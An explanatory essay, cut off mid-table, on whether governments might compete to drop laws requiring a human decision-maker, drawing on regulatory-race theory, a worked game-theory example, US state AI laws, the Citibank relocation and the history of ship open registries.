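# Regulatory competition and laws that require a human decision-maker

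## What is a human-decision requirement, and what would a race to drop it look like?

Many laws contain a *human-decision requirement*, a rule that a human must hold an office, make or review a decision, or perform a professional act. Older rules of this kind attracted little attention as limits on machines, because no machine could have sat on a company board or prescribed a drug. Software can now do some of this work. A government that dropped the requirement could therefore let firms operate more cheaply or quickly, and firms might move there. Other governments would then have a reason to drop it too, even if they thought it was a good rule.

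Economists and political scientists have long studied this pattern in fields such as labour law, banking and pollution control. *Regulatory competition* means governments set rules to attract or keep mobile firms, people or assets. It becomes a *race to the bottom* when each government lowers a standard that all of them would prefer to keep.

### Three kinds of requirement

A *reserved office* is a post that only a human may hold. For example, Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American companies incorporated in that state, requires every director to be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company or other legal entity.

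A *required review* puts a human between an automated recommendation and the person it affects. California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, covers how health insurers check whether a treatment requested by a doctor is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI legislation, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues of the case, must decide medical necessity and must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

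A *reserved profession* is one in which only licence-holders may perform certain acts. In the United States, a federal provision in the U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, allows a pharmacy to dispense a drug that is unsafe without professional supervision only if a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug" has prescribed it. The provision does not expressly require the practitioner to be human. That requirement comes from licensing law, which is mostly state law, so a single state can try to loosen it, as Utah is doing with a pilot of automated prescriptions.

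Writers on technology law often use the term "human in the loop", which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. A human-decision requirement is broader because it can apply even when no algorithm is involved, as does Delaware's rule that directors must be human.

American legislatures are currently adding human-decision requirements more than removing them. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a surge of them in the states. Washington State passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, and Rhode Island barred AI from replacing therapists while allowing it to support them. California's governor has signed an act that stops employers from leaving the disciplining or firing of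 workers to AI alone, according to Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The states did this even though President Trump had warned them not to regulate AI. These laws are evidence against a race already being under way in the United States, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a state had dropped a rule and gained by it. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, also reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader AI bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry's development, which hints at a competitive motive.

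### What the rules secure and what they cost

Lawmakers want the human to serve several purposes, including accountability. When a Californian insurer refuses a treatment, its written notice to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Lawmakers also want a check on error, which is why SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the individual patient. A third purpose is to preserve human influence over institutions, because a person whose signature is necessary can withhold it. Crootof and colleagues add other roles, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down, which they call friction. They also warn that regulators often insert humans carelessly. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes may satisfy a statute while achieving very little of what lawmakers wanted.

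The rules also protect livelihoods. The California State Senate page on SB 1120 presents the bill as a measure for human oversight and names its sponsor as the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians. Khan writes that unions and labour advocates see such provisions as a vital protection against job loss. This matters for competition between governments because a rule with organised defenders at home is harder to repeal than one would expect from its costs alone.

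Requiring a human decision-maker adds wages and delay, and limits the number of decisions. SB 1120 gives an insurer five business days for an ordinary request and at most 72 hours for an urgent one, and the state may fine it for missing a deadline. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (West Hawaii Today, 2025) reported that the Department of Managed Health Care also audits denial rates. If a clinician spends ten minutes on each file, they can review 48 in an eight-hour day, and an insurer that wants to issue twice as many refusals needs twice as many clinicians. Software has no comparable limit, so the saving from dropping the human reviewer grows with the number of decisions.

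Whether governments would compete over the rule depends partly on how much dropping it would save. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, a survey of why governments' policies grow alike, Holzinger and Knill (2005) expect that competition will not lead governments to change a regulation that has little effect on production costs.

### Connecting factors

A firm can save money by moving only if the move changes which law applies to it. The fact that determines which law applies is called the *connecting factor*. It may be where a company is registered, where a patient lives, or which port a ship is in.

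The law governing a company's board depends on where the company is registered. A company can change its registration by filing papers, without moving its factories, staff or customers. Delaware does not require the board to be physically present, and lets it meet and keep offices outside the state. If another state or country allowed software to sit on a board, a company that dislikes Delaware's rule that directors must be human could in principle adopt that law by registering there.

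Suppose a firm wants its software to prescribe drugs to patients in Ohio. Even if it puts its servers in Utah and registers in Delaware, Ohio's rules on who may prescribe still apply, because the patient and the pharmacy that hands over the drug are in Ohio. The firm can avoid those rules only by giving up its Ohio patients. Similarly, SB 1120 places a duty on the health plan in its dealings with the people it covers and extends that duty to any contractor that does the reviewing, so a plan can't avoid it by sending the work to a company elsewhere.

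One would therefore expect competition to threaten rules that depend on registration much more than rules that follow the person affected. In the examples so far, though, the director rule is easy to escape, but most companies would gain little from doing so because filling a board seat with a human is cheap. Having clinicians review every refusal is expensive, so companies would gain more from escaping that rule, but it is hard to escape. The director rule could become more of a burden for a company that wanted software to make its decisions faster than a board could follow.

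### The chain a race needs

A race to drop a human-decision requirement has four links:

1. One jurisdiction drops the requirement.
2. Activity moves there because of the change.
3. Other jurisdictions lose something that they value.
4. They drop the requirement too, in order to stop the loss.

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and financial regulation. They say a race requires that firms move in response to differences in regulation and that governments shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Splitting the conditions into four links makes it easier to see where a supposed race breaks down.

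A jurisdiction has dropped the requirement only if someone may now lawfully do something without a human that previously required one. Announcing an "AI-friendly" law is not enough, because another rule may still require the human. For example, a state licence for software to prescribe drugs would not settle whether the software counted as a practitioner under federal drug law. A *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised programme that waives named rules for approved participants for a limited time, is a partial case because the rules apply again when the waiver ends.

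Movement is harder to establish. Registrations or licences may rise in the permissive jurisdiction, but some of the newcomers will be new firms that would never have set up elsewhere, and others will have come for low taxes or good courts. It would be much stronger evidence if identifiable firms left one jurisdiction for the other soon after the change, and only in the line of business that the rule had covered. Equal growth in other lines of business would suggest that something else drew them. It also matters what moved, because *regulatory arbitrage*, moving or restructuring an activity so that a less demanding law applies to it, may involve only a certificate and a postal address.

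That affects what other jurisdictions lose. If a thousand companies register elsewhere but keep their offices and staff where they are, their old home loses filing fees and perhaps some business for its lawyers. This loss would matter to a small state that depends on such fees, but might be negligible for a large one. Budgets and employment figures can show the material losses. A government may also value its influence over how companies behave, though nobody publishes figures for that. Some governments may be glad to see an activity leave, and they would have no reason to compete for it.

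If the last link holds, the governments that have lost most should be among the first to change their rules, they should do so after the loss, and their recorded debates should show some worry about departures. The link fails if those governments keep the rule, or if the governments that drop it had lost nothing. In a race to the *bottom*, the governments that drop the requirement must also have preferred to keep it. Willingness to accept a *floor*, a minimum standard imposed on all competitors by a treaty, a higher authority or a large market, would be a good sign of that preference, because a government that thinks the requirement is obsolete has no reason to want one.

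The full sequence happens only if every step does. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening, given the one before, the sequence would be completed about one time in sixteen.

Counting laws will not reveal a race in its early stages. Holzinger and Knill measure convergence by the fall in the standard deviation of policies across countries, and its direction by the shift in the average. If fifty states all have a requirement, and each scores 1 for having it and 0 for not, the standard deviation is zero. It rises to 0.14 when one state drops the rule, peaks at 0.5 when twenty-five have dropped it, and then falls. The first half of a race therefore looks like growing variety on this measure. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that lasting variety is the common outcome, because political pressures inside each jurisdiction produce different rules. Distinguishing a race from lasting variety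 requires evidence about how states are changing their rules and why.

### Parallel change and bare threats

Many governments may drop a requirement within a few years of one another without any race. Holzinger and Knill describe independent problem-solving, in which governments respond separately to the same conditions, like people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. They also describe governments that learn from a neighbour's experience or copy a widespread policy to conform. Suppose good trials found that software renewed routine prescriptions as safely as doctors, and twenty states then changed their laws. The sequence of dates might look just like a race, but these states would have acted even if no firm had been able to move.

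A legislature's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether it is in a race, because one that fears losing business can easily describe its bill as modernisation. How much business each state stands to lose is a better guide. In a race, states with much to lose should drop the requirement early and states with nothing to lose should mostly keep it. If states are instead changing in parallel, each for its own reasons, the two groups should behave alike. The difference affects whether a common minimum standard would help. It would protect governments from a race that none of them wanted, but if the change was parallel, it would preserve a rule that each had decided to abandon.

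Firms also threaten to leave and then stay. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, complained that the European Union's draft AI Act went too far. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operating in Europe if it could not, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) reported that he had withdrawn the threat within two days. OpenAI stayed, so the episode is not evidence that strict rules drive activity away.

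A government that believes a threat to leave may drop a rule even if no firm would have left. Holzinger and Knill include potential threats of departure among the pressures that make up regulatory competition. Legislators have trouble judging such threats. In *Antitrust Regulation*, Lamoreaux recalls a 2008 conference at which Barney Frank, then a senior member of the US Congress, described how effectively businesses resisted new rules by claiming that the costs would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether Frank and other legislators had any way to assess those threats. Frank answered that they needed scholars' guidance on this kind of question.

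The credibility of a company's threat to leave depends partly on the connecting factor, the fact that brings the company under a jurisdiction's law. OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers to carry out its threat, which is a lot to lose to escape a regulation. A company that threatens to change its place of registration only has to file paperwork, so a government has more reason to believe it.

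## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards?

Economists first wrote about competition between governments as a good thing. In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout pointed out that people in a large urban area can choose among many towns, each with its own taxes and services. A family that values good schools can choose a town that taxes heavily to fund them, while a couple without children can choose one with lower taxes. If enough people move for such reasons, each town ends up with residents who want roughly what it provides.

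Tiebout's argument implies that people benefit when states differ in whether they require a human decision-maker. One state could require a clinician to review every refusal of treatment and accept higher insurance premiums, while its neighbour let software decide and had lower ones. People who cared about the difference could live in the state that suited them. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found in their survey that races are rare, and they say the more common pattern resembles this sorting.

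The argument holds only under conditions that are rare even in integrated markets. Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, lists several: people and capital must move freely, people must know what each place offers and have many places to choose from, and governments must be free to write their own laws but unable to copy a rival's successful ideas. For rules about human decision-makers, a more important condition is that whoever chooses a jurisdiction also lives with the consequences. This is true in Tiebout's model, where people choose the town they live in. But when a company chooses where to register, many of the consequences fall on its customers, who may be anywhere.

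### When firms do the choosing

In 1988 Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab modeled competition between jurisdictions for capital. In their model, each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on local pollution, and its residents both work there and breathe the air. Capital can go anywhere, so it must earn the same return everywhere. If one jurisdiction tightens its pollution limit, some capital leaves until what remains earns the usual return. Local workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. Residents therefore tighten the limit only as long as the cleaner air is worth more to them than the wages they give up. The limit they choose is also the best one for the country as a whole.

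A jurisdiction that has to rely on a tax on capital has a reason to loosen its pollution limit too far, because each extra factory brings in tax revenue as well as wages. Oates and Schwab found that competition can also lead to the wrong standards when officials care more about the size of their budget than about residents, or when residents have conflicting interests because only some of them live on wages.

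The legal scholar Richard Revesz drew on formal models of this sort to argue that competition between states would loosen environmental rules and leave the country better off. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, replied that the models assume away three common problems. Officials can't measure the costs and benefits of a rule perfectly, they don't always do what citizens want, and pollution crosses borders. *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (2001), a paper on banking regulators, gives an example of the last problem. For many years Britain did not control sulphur emissions from its power stations, because the wind blew the sulphur out to sea and most of the damage occurred in continental Europe.

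Decisions made by software can cross borders even more easily than sulphur pollution. A company registered in one small state can use software to decide on loans for people in all fifty, so very few of the people it treats badly will be voters in the state whose law governs its board.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other side does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. An invented example shows how a human-decision requirement could produce one.

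Firms in two states, East and West, make a total of 1,000,000 decisions a year, half in each state. Each state earns a $10 fee for every decision made there. Both require a human to review every decision. Each review costs the firm $40 and prevents an average of $60 of harm, of which 5% would fall on residents of each state and 90% on people elsewhere. Moving business to the other state costs a firm $25 per decision. Each government counts only its fees and the harm to its own residents.

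While both states keep the rule, each earns $5 million a year. If East alone drops it, firms in West can save $40 per decision by spending $25 to move, so they all do. East collects $10 million in fees, but its residents suffer $3 of harm from each of the million unreviewed decisions, which leaves East with $7 million. West collects no fees and its residents also suffer $3 million of harm, so its result is −$3 million. If both states drop the rule at once, no firm has a reason to move. Each state collects $5 million, suffers $3 million of harm and is left with $2 million.

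East therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever West does. It gets $7 million instead of $5 million if West keeps the rule, and $2 million instead of −$3 million if West drops it. West faces the same choice, so both drop the rule and get $2 million each instead of $5 million. The world loses too, because the firms save $40 million while other people suffer $60 million of harm.

The fee has the same role here as the tax on capital in Oates and Schwab's model. Without it, a state that dropped the rule would harm its own residents and gain nothing. The share of harm that falls at home also matters. At some shares, a state would not drop the rule first but would follow another state that did. If 10% of the harm fell on each state, East would not go first, because it would end up with $4 million instead of the $5 million it has already. But if West had dropped the rule, East would follow,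 because it would lose $1 million by following and $6 million by keeping the rule.

The outcome also depends on timing. The example assumes that the two governments choose simultaneously, but in practice West might react after East's announcement and before West's firms had left. East would then end up with $2 million and regret having started. If West reacted too late, the firms would already have paid to move and would have no reason to pay again to return to a state that now offered the same thing. West therefore has to act on the threat of departure before it can know whether the threat is real.

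If the two states are equal, starting the race is a poor gamble, because East could gain $2 million if West is slow to respond but lose $3 million if West is quick. A small state has more to gain and less to lose. Suppose East begins with only a tenth of the business, earning $1 million, and bears only 1% of the harm. If it drops the rule, it gets $9.4 million if West is slow and $0.4 million if West matches it at once, a gain of $8.4 million or a loss of $0.6 million. This suggests that races will start in small jurisdictions, which have little business to lose and few residents who would be harmed.

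Either of two changes would end the race between East and West.

| Result in $ millions a year | Both keep the rule | Only East drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving costs $25 | East 5, West 5 | East 7, West −3 | East 2, West 2 |
| Moving costs more than $40 | East 5, West 5 | East 3.5, West 3.5 | East 2, West 2 |
| The rule follows the person affected | East 5, West 5 | East 2, West 5 | East 2, West 2 |

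If moving costs a firm more than the $40 it would save, no firm moves. A state that drops the rule then attracts no new fees and exposes its residents to half a million unreviewed decisions, which costs the state $1.5 million. The state does better to keep the rule, whatever its neighbour does.

The other change is to the connecting factor. Suppose the law of the place where the affected person lives decides whether a human must review the decision. A firm then saves nothing by moving, because it has to follow the same rules for the same people wherever it is. If 5% of the people affected live in East, East's rule covers 50,000 decisions. Dropping the rule would cause $60 of harm per decision, or $3 million in total, all of it to East's own residents. East would gain no business in return, so it would keep the rule.

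Antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and price-fixing, works much like this. Fox, in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, contrasts it with company law, where states can compete to be a firm's legal home. Many countries apply their antitrust law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, so a cartel can't escape it by moving its headquarters. Fox found little competition between countries to attract investment through lax antitrust law, and at most a modest race to the bottom. This is what we would expect from the example, although it may also be that most firms care too little about antitrust law to move because of it.

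### Why states copy one another

In East and West's game a state gains by differing from its neighbour. States can also gain by being alike, as Magnuson argued in *The Race to the Middle* (2020). He gives four reasons why an American state might prefer a law that many others already have:

- Legislators can see how the law has worked elsewhere.
- Companies and their lawyers know it already.
- Firms that operate in several states save money when the rules match.
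- Congress is less likely to override a state whose law is ordinary.

Magnuson illustrates the argument with a game in which a state can undercut other states' laws, improve on them or copy them. Under the payoffs he assumes, copying is always at least as good as the alternatives. The game therefore shows that a race to the middle is possible, but not how common it is.

Magnuson has stronger evidence that familiarity affects the choice of legal form. Investors in American start-ups usually insist on an ordinary corporation, even though the government taxes its profits twice. Magnuson cites studies which found that investors could raise their returns by more than 5% if they used a limited liability company instead and made better use of its tax deductions. Many theorists think that lawyers and investors stay with the corporation partly because they know it well. Firms might similarly pass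 up the savings from incorporating in a state that allowed software to sit on a board, at least until other firms had tried it.

The history of the limited liability company also shows how copying can spread a new law. Wyoming created the form in 1977. It protects owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but the government taxes the profits only once. For years it was unclear whether regulators and judges would accept it. In 1988 the federal tax agency confirmed the tax treatment. Eighteen states had such laws by 1992, and all fifty by 1996. Scholars disagree about whether this was a race to the bottom, a race to the top or neither, and the dates alone don't show which view is right.

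Copying between states would at first slow a race to drop human-decision requirements and later speed it up. The usual law today requires a human, so a state that wants its law to match other states' keeps the requirement. If twenty or thirty states dropped it, the rest would tend to drop it too, for the same reason, even if they had lost no business. The history of the limited liability company also suggests that an outside decision, such as a federal agency's ruling, can matter more than the first state's law. Magnuson expects more copying when a law is complex. A rule that a director must be human is simple, but a law that lets software direct a company would have to settle who is liable for the software's mistakes and who can remove it, so a cautious legislature would have good reason to wait for a version it could copy.

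States may also follow their neighbours because voters compare them. Carruthers and Lamoreaux cite a 1995 paper by Timothy Besley and Anne Case on "yardstick competition", in which voters judge their own government by the performance of those nearby. If patients in the next state could renew a prescription in a minute, a governor might face pressure to allow the same even if no doctor or company had left. Carruthers and Lamoreaux conclude that when regulations do converge, the cause is more often imitation or deliberate harmonisation than a race.

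### What happened in labour, environmental and banking law

Most evidence on whether firms move comes from environmental regulation. Compliance is expensive for factories that pollute, and some states and countries demand more than others. The economist Arik Levinson's review of this research, quoted by Radaelli, found that environmental regulations do not deter investment to any significant degree. Labour costs, access to markets, an existing industrial base and local opposition to new plants all affect where a firm builds. A company with plants in several countries may also find it cheaper to run them all to the strictest standard. There is evidence that German and American companies use the same environmental standards in developing countries as they do at home.

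These results fit the example's second row, in which moving costs more than it saves. A factory is expensive to relocate, and pollution control is only one of its costs. The results are weaker evidence about rules that a firm can avoid by filing paperwork.

Governments also seem less eager to compete than the theory of a race suggests. Radaelli reports that Susanne Schmidt, who studied insurance and road haulage in France and Germany, found a great deal of policy change but very little competition between the two countries' rules. This was despite mutual recognition in the European Union, which lets a firm that complies with its home country's rules sell in other member states and so should encourage governments to use lighter rules to attract firms. A study of British and German banking regulation likewise found that domestic politics mattered more than competition.

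In labour law, fear of a race to the bottom has sometimes held back reform. Early in the twentieth century, American states passed laws against child labour, largely on moral grounds. According to Swire, progress slowed because industrial Northern states feared losing factories to the South, where child labour was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. The Northern states' fear is the kind of evidence one would look for in a race to the bottom, but it slowed the tightening of standards rather than making states repeal existing rules.

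Research on minimum wages bears on whether such fears are justified. Magnuson notes that after several states raised their minimum wage, studies found no fall in employment when the increase was moderate, though other economists dispute this. One of the best-known studies compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Restaurants have to be near their customers, so its finding is weak evidence about employers that could serve the same customers from another state.

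Poorer countries that export similar goods may be more exposed to pressure to lower standards. In *The Race to the Bottom from the Bottom*, Chau and Kanbur modelled competition among such countries over labour and environmental standards. They found that a race to the bottom is possible but not inevitable, depending on demand in rich countries and the relative sizes of the exporters.

Banking is the clearest case of a race to lower standards. In March 1980 Citibank announced it would move its credit card business from New York to Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where the law was more favourable. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that a nationally chartered bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. A bank could therefore escape the interest limits of every state where its customers lived by moving one office. Other banks followed. According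 to Vanatta's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, the relocations effectively nullified state limits on interest rates across the country.

The case closely resembles East and West. The connecting factor was the bank's home, moving a card business cost little compared with the extra interest it could earn, and South Dakota was a small state that gained a new industry while most of the borrowers lived elsewhere. The case also shows that the four-link chain can be shorter, because other states could keep their interest limits and still lose the protection once those limits no longer bound the banks that had moved. A human-decision requirement could fail in the same way if a firm registered in one state could lawfully make decisions about people in all the others.

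A choice between legal systems does not always lead to competition between them. American banks can choose between a state charter and a federal one, but Butler and Macey's *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* disputes that this amounts to real competition.

Carruthers and Lamoreaux conclude that races are rare, which is a good starting assumption for rules in general. Their conclusion is less reassuring for a rule with the features that Citibank exploited: the firm controls the connecting factor, moving costs little, and the customers live elsewhere. Radaelli adds that firms can exploit differences between laws only if they can compare those laws. Comparison is hard when two countries' systems differ in many ways, but much easier between American states whose laws are similar except that one does not require a human decision-maker.

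### What cheaper AI changes

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score with AI on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

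If the law requires a human to review what the software has already decided, the firm pays for both, so the saving from dropping the human does not grow as the software gets cheaper. If the review costs $40, removing it saves $40 whether the software costs $20 or nothing.

When a law requires a human to do work that software could do, cheaper AI increases what a firm would save by moving to a jurisdiction without that requirement. Suppose a human decision costs $40 and an equally good software decision costs $20. Avoiding the requirement saves $20, which is less than a moving cost of $25. If the software's price falls 13-fold in a year, to about $1.54, the saving rises to $38.46 and firms would move. The same fall the next year would add only about $1.42. The saving can never exceed the $40 that the human costs, and it is already close to that limit for tasks that software does for a few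 cents.

The exact rate of decline is therefore not very important. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, the $20 decision would cost $6.19 after a year, and firms would still move. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given level of performance to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A firm that uses software for real decisions also has to pay for checking, security and correcting mistakes, and these costs may fall more slowly.

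Cheap software probably has a larger effect by increasing the number of decisions that firms make. Much of the cost of changing a company's registration is fixed, since the lawyers' fees do not depend on how many loans the company approves. If moving costs $2.5 million, a firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year would pay $25 per decision. If cheaper AI lets it make 1,000,000 decisions a year, the cost falls to $2.50 per decision, and the firm would move to avoid even a brief human check that cost $3.

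High moving costs may therefore protect a rule today but not in a few years. A rule that follows the person affected doesn't have this weakness, but cheaper software gives firms more reason to lobby against it, because each reviewer they must employ becomes a larger share of their costs.

### When the rule costs more than it prevents

The example so far is based on the assumption that human review prevents more harm ($60) than it costs ($40), which critics of such rules would dispute. If review prevented only $30 of harm, the world would gain $10 from each decision no longer reviewed by a human, and competition would be removing a wasteful rule.

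Swire suggests asking separately whether competition makes rules laxer and whether the result is undesirable, two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines. In the dispute over company charters, for example, William Cary and Ralph Winter agreed that competition had made the rules laxer but disagreed about whether this was bad. Revesz took a position like Winter's on environmental law. Swire notes that rules can also be too strict, as when neighbourhoods block a facility whose total benefits exceed its costs. A profession that earns its living from mandatory reviews might similarly preserve a requirement that is no longer useful.

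The governments' behaviour can't show whether a rule is worth keeping. If review prevents only $30 of harm, each state's share is $1.50 per decision. East gets $5 million if both states keep the rule, $8.5 million if it alone drops it, −$1.5 million if only West drops it and $3.5 million if both do. This is still a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would sign a treaty to keep the rule, because it would prevent harm to their residents and they would ignore firms' larger savings from dropping the rule. Willingness to accept a common floor can therefore reveal a race, but it doesn't show that the floor would benefit everyone.

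Whether a requirement is worthwhile depends on how much harm the human prevents, and this can change. If a reviewer catches a fixed share of the software's mistakes and the software becomes half as likely to make them, the benefit of review falls from $60 to $30 while its cost stays at $40. On these figures, the requirement is no longer worth keeping.

Some of the benefits lawmakers want from a human decision-maker have no obvious price. Swire makes a similar point about environmental law, where efficiency is hard to define because much of what is at stake is never bought or sold. A patient may value having a named doctor who must answer for a refusal, even if the doctor makes as many mistakes as the software. Citizens may want officials who can refuse an order. If these benefits are worth more than $10 per decision, they would justify keeping the review that costs $40 and prevents $30 of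 harm. Voters in different places could reasonably disagree about that, and where the rule follows the person affected, each place can choose its own rule without losing firms to the others.

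## What happened when shipowners could choose a flag with no national crew rule?

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which country's crew rules they follow. Every merchant ship must be registered in one country, its *flag state*. That country's law applies aboard, even on the high seas, and its government certifies the ship and its officers. Changing the flag state takes some paperwork, a fee and a new port name on the stern, and the ship can keep carrying the same cargo between the same ports.

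Traditional maritime countries mostly used to let a ship fly their flag only if its owner, its officers and much of its crew were nationals. Panama in the 1920s and Liberia from 1948 built up *open registries*, which accept ships from owners with no real tie to the country. Critics call these *flags of convenience*. Owners paid a fee, owed the flag state little or no tax on the ship's earnings, and could hire officers and sailors of any nationality.

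Ship registries with no national crew rule are the closest historical parallel to a state dropping a human-decision requirement. A rule that the captain must be Norwegian, like a rule that the captain must be human, restricts who may do the work without setting a standard for how well they do it. Both rules raise costs by excluding cheaper alternatives. One difference is that shipowners had a ready supply of qualified foreign officers, whereas replacing a human captain with software requires software that is able to command a ship.

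Liberia's registry had little to do with Liberia. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, founded the company that ran it. That company's successor, based in Virginia, fell out with Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, over how much money he demanded, and moved its business to the Marshall Islands. It now runs that country's registry, the third largest in the world.

By the late 1960s Liberia had the largest registered fleet of any country. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page from the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons on 1 January 2026. Ships registered in Liberia accounted for 447 million tons, those in Panama for 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands for 318 million, together about 45% of the total. Greek companies owned the most tonnage, 397 million, followed by Chinese and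 Japanese companies. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping research institute ISL, reports that only 789 ships fly the Greek flag and that the ten largest open registries hold more than half of the world's tonnage.

These figures show that activity moved, at least on paper. They can't show how much the freedom to hire crew of any nationality attracted shipowners, because open registries also offered low taxes. The response of the countries that lost ships is more informative, because several of them changed their crew rules specifically.

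### Norway, Denmark and Germany follow

Norway had more than 48 million deadweight tons of shipping under its flag at the start of 1977 and about 10 million a decade later. *Changes in the Distribution of the World Fleet, 1970-87* found that this was the largest relative fall of any major fleet between 1973 and 1987. A collapse in the shipping market caused part of the decline by forcing many owners to sell, but the study attributes a large share to "flagging out", in which the owner keeps the ship and changes its flag. Companies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still owned about 80% of the tonnage that moved from Norway to flags of convenience.

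Norwegian politicians wanted to keep their crew rule. In 1981 a parliamentary committee on shipping agreed unanimously that the industry should be based on Norwegian ships, the Norwegian flag and Norwegian seafarers. When a shipowner proposed an international register in 1984, even the shipowners' association was lukewarm. After owners moved a great deal of tonnage abroad in 1985 and 1986, the association came to support the proposal, and the politicians followed. The seafarers' unions compared the plan to apartheid because foreigners would earn less than Norwegians for the same work. A Labour government consulted the unions for about a year, then went ahead with the register despite their objections.

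The Norwegian International Ship Register opened on 1 July 1987. It was a *second register*, a separate list of ships under the same national flag but with looser rules. According to *Decision 085/16/COL* (2016) by the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices Norway's compliance with European market rules, the main difference from Norway's ordinary register is that owners may employ people from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) at the wages paid in those workers' home countries.

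When the register opened, just under 500 ships flew the Norwegian flag, with a capacity of 8.9 million dwt. Norwegians owned a similar number of ships under foreign flags, with almost 16 million dwt. By 1991 the Norwegian-flagged fleet had recovered to almost 38 million dwt.

Estimates from the early 1990s suggest that most of that recovery came from second-hand ships bought abroad, which made up 60% of the new register, while returning ships made up about 20%. The shipping market had improved, ships were cheap, and Norwegian investors could claim large tax deductions for buying them. Still, the returning ships would amount to 7.6 million dwt (20% of 38 million), roughly half of what Norwegians had held under foreign flags in 1987. The relaxed rule probably also explains why investors put so many of the simple, older ships they bought under the Norwegian flag. Only modern and specialised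 ships had been able to cover their costs when they carried Norwegian crews.

Denmark opened a second register in 1988 and Germany in 1989. By the early 1990s each held about 7 million dwt, while Norway's held some 40 million. Germany's register also allows owners to pay foreign seafarers at home-country rates, according to *German International Shipping Register (GIS)*, which Deutsche Flagge publishes on behalf of the German flag authorities.

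All four links of the chain held in this case: Panama and Liberia had no national crew rule, ships moved to them, the traditional maritime countries lost tonnage and jobs, and those countries then relaxed their own rules to stop the loss. The order of events also fits a regulatory race. Norway, which had lost the most, relaxed its rule before Denmark and Germany did. Its politicians had said they wanted to keep the rule, and the ships left before it changed. This was a race, but Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that races are rare still stands.

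Second registers then drew ships from other traditional maritime countries. PortNews' *Brostrom to reflag to Denmark* reported that the shipping company Brostrom was moving its last 11 Swedish-flagged tankers to Denmark's second register. Brostrom's chief executive said running tankers under the Swedish flag was not viable, and cited access to an international register and a favourable tonnage tax as reasons for the move. Here too, though, changing flag meant changing both tax and crew rules.

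A country that has relaxed the rule finds it hard to restore the rule alone. MarineLink reported that a Danish committee had concluded that abolishing Denmark's second-register scheme would, in the long term, lead to significantly fewer Danish sailors and fewer ships under the Danish flag. The head of the Danish shipowners' association predicted a massive departure of ships. She had an interest in saying so, but Norway's experience makes the prediction plausible.

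The new registers did not remove every restriction. Norway required owners to have a collective agreement with a union, Norwegian or foreign. Denmark still generally requires the master, the officer in command of the ship, to be a citizen of an EU or EEA country, though the Danish Maritime Authority can make exceptions for specific vessels. Other officers and crew can come from any country whose certificates Denmark recognises. Restricting a single post adds little to the wage bill, so an owner has less reason to change flags over it. This is mildly reassuring for rules that reserve just one post for a human.

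### What the relaxed rule saved

The Norwegian-flagged fleet recovered much better than Norwegian jobs at sea. The number of Norwegian seafarers had halved between 1973 and 1987, to about 17,000. In 2000, almost 4,000 Norwegians, mainly officers, worked on ships in the international register, compared with almost 15,000 on ships in the ordinary register. Norway kept ships, fees and business for its brokers, insurers and lawyers, but gave up most of the jobs at sea that the crew rule had protected.

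Statistics Norway's *The Norwegian-controlled foreign registered merchant fleet* shows that even the recovery in tonnage did not last. The figures below are in millions of gross tons, a measure of a ship's size.

| Year | International register, Norwegian companies | International register, foreign companies | Ordinary register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1990 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
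| 1995 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 2006 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

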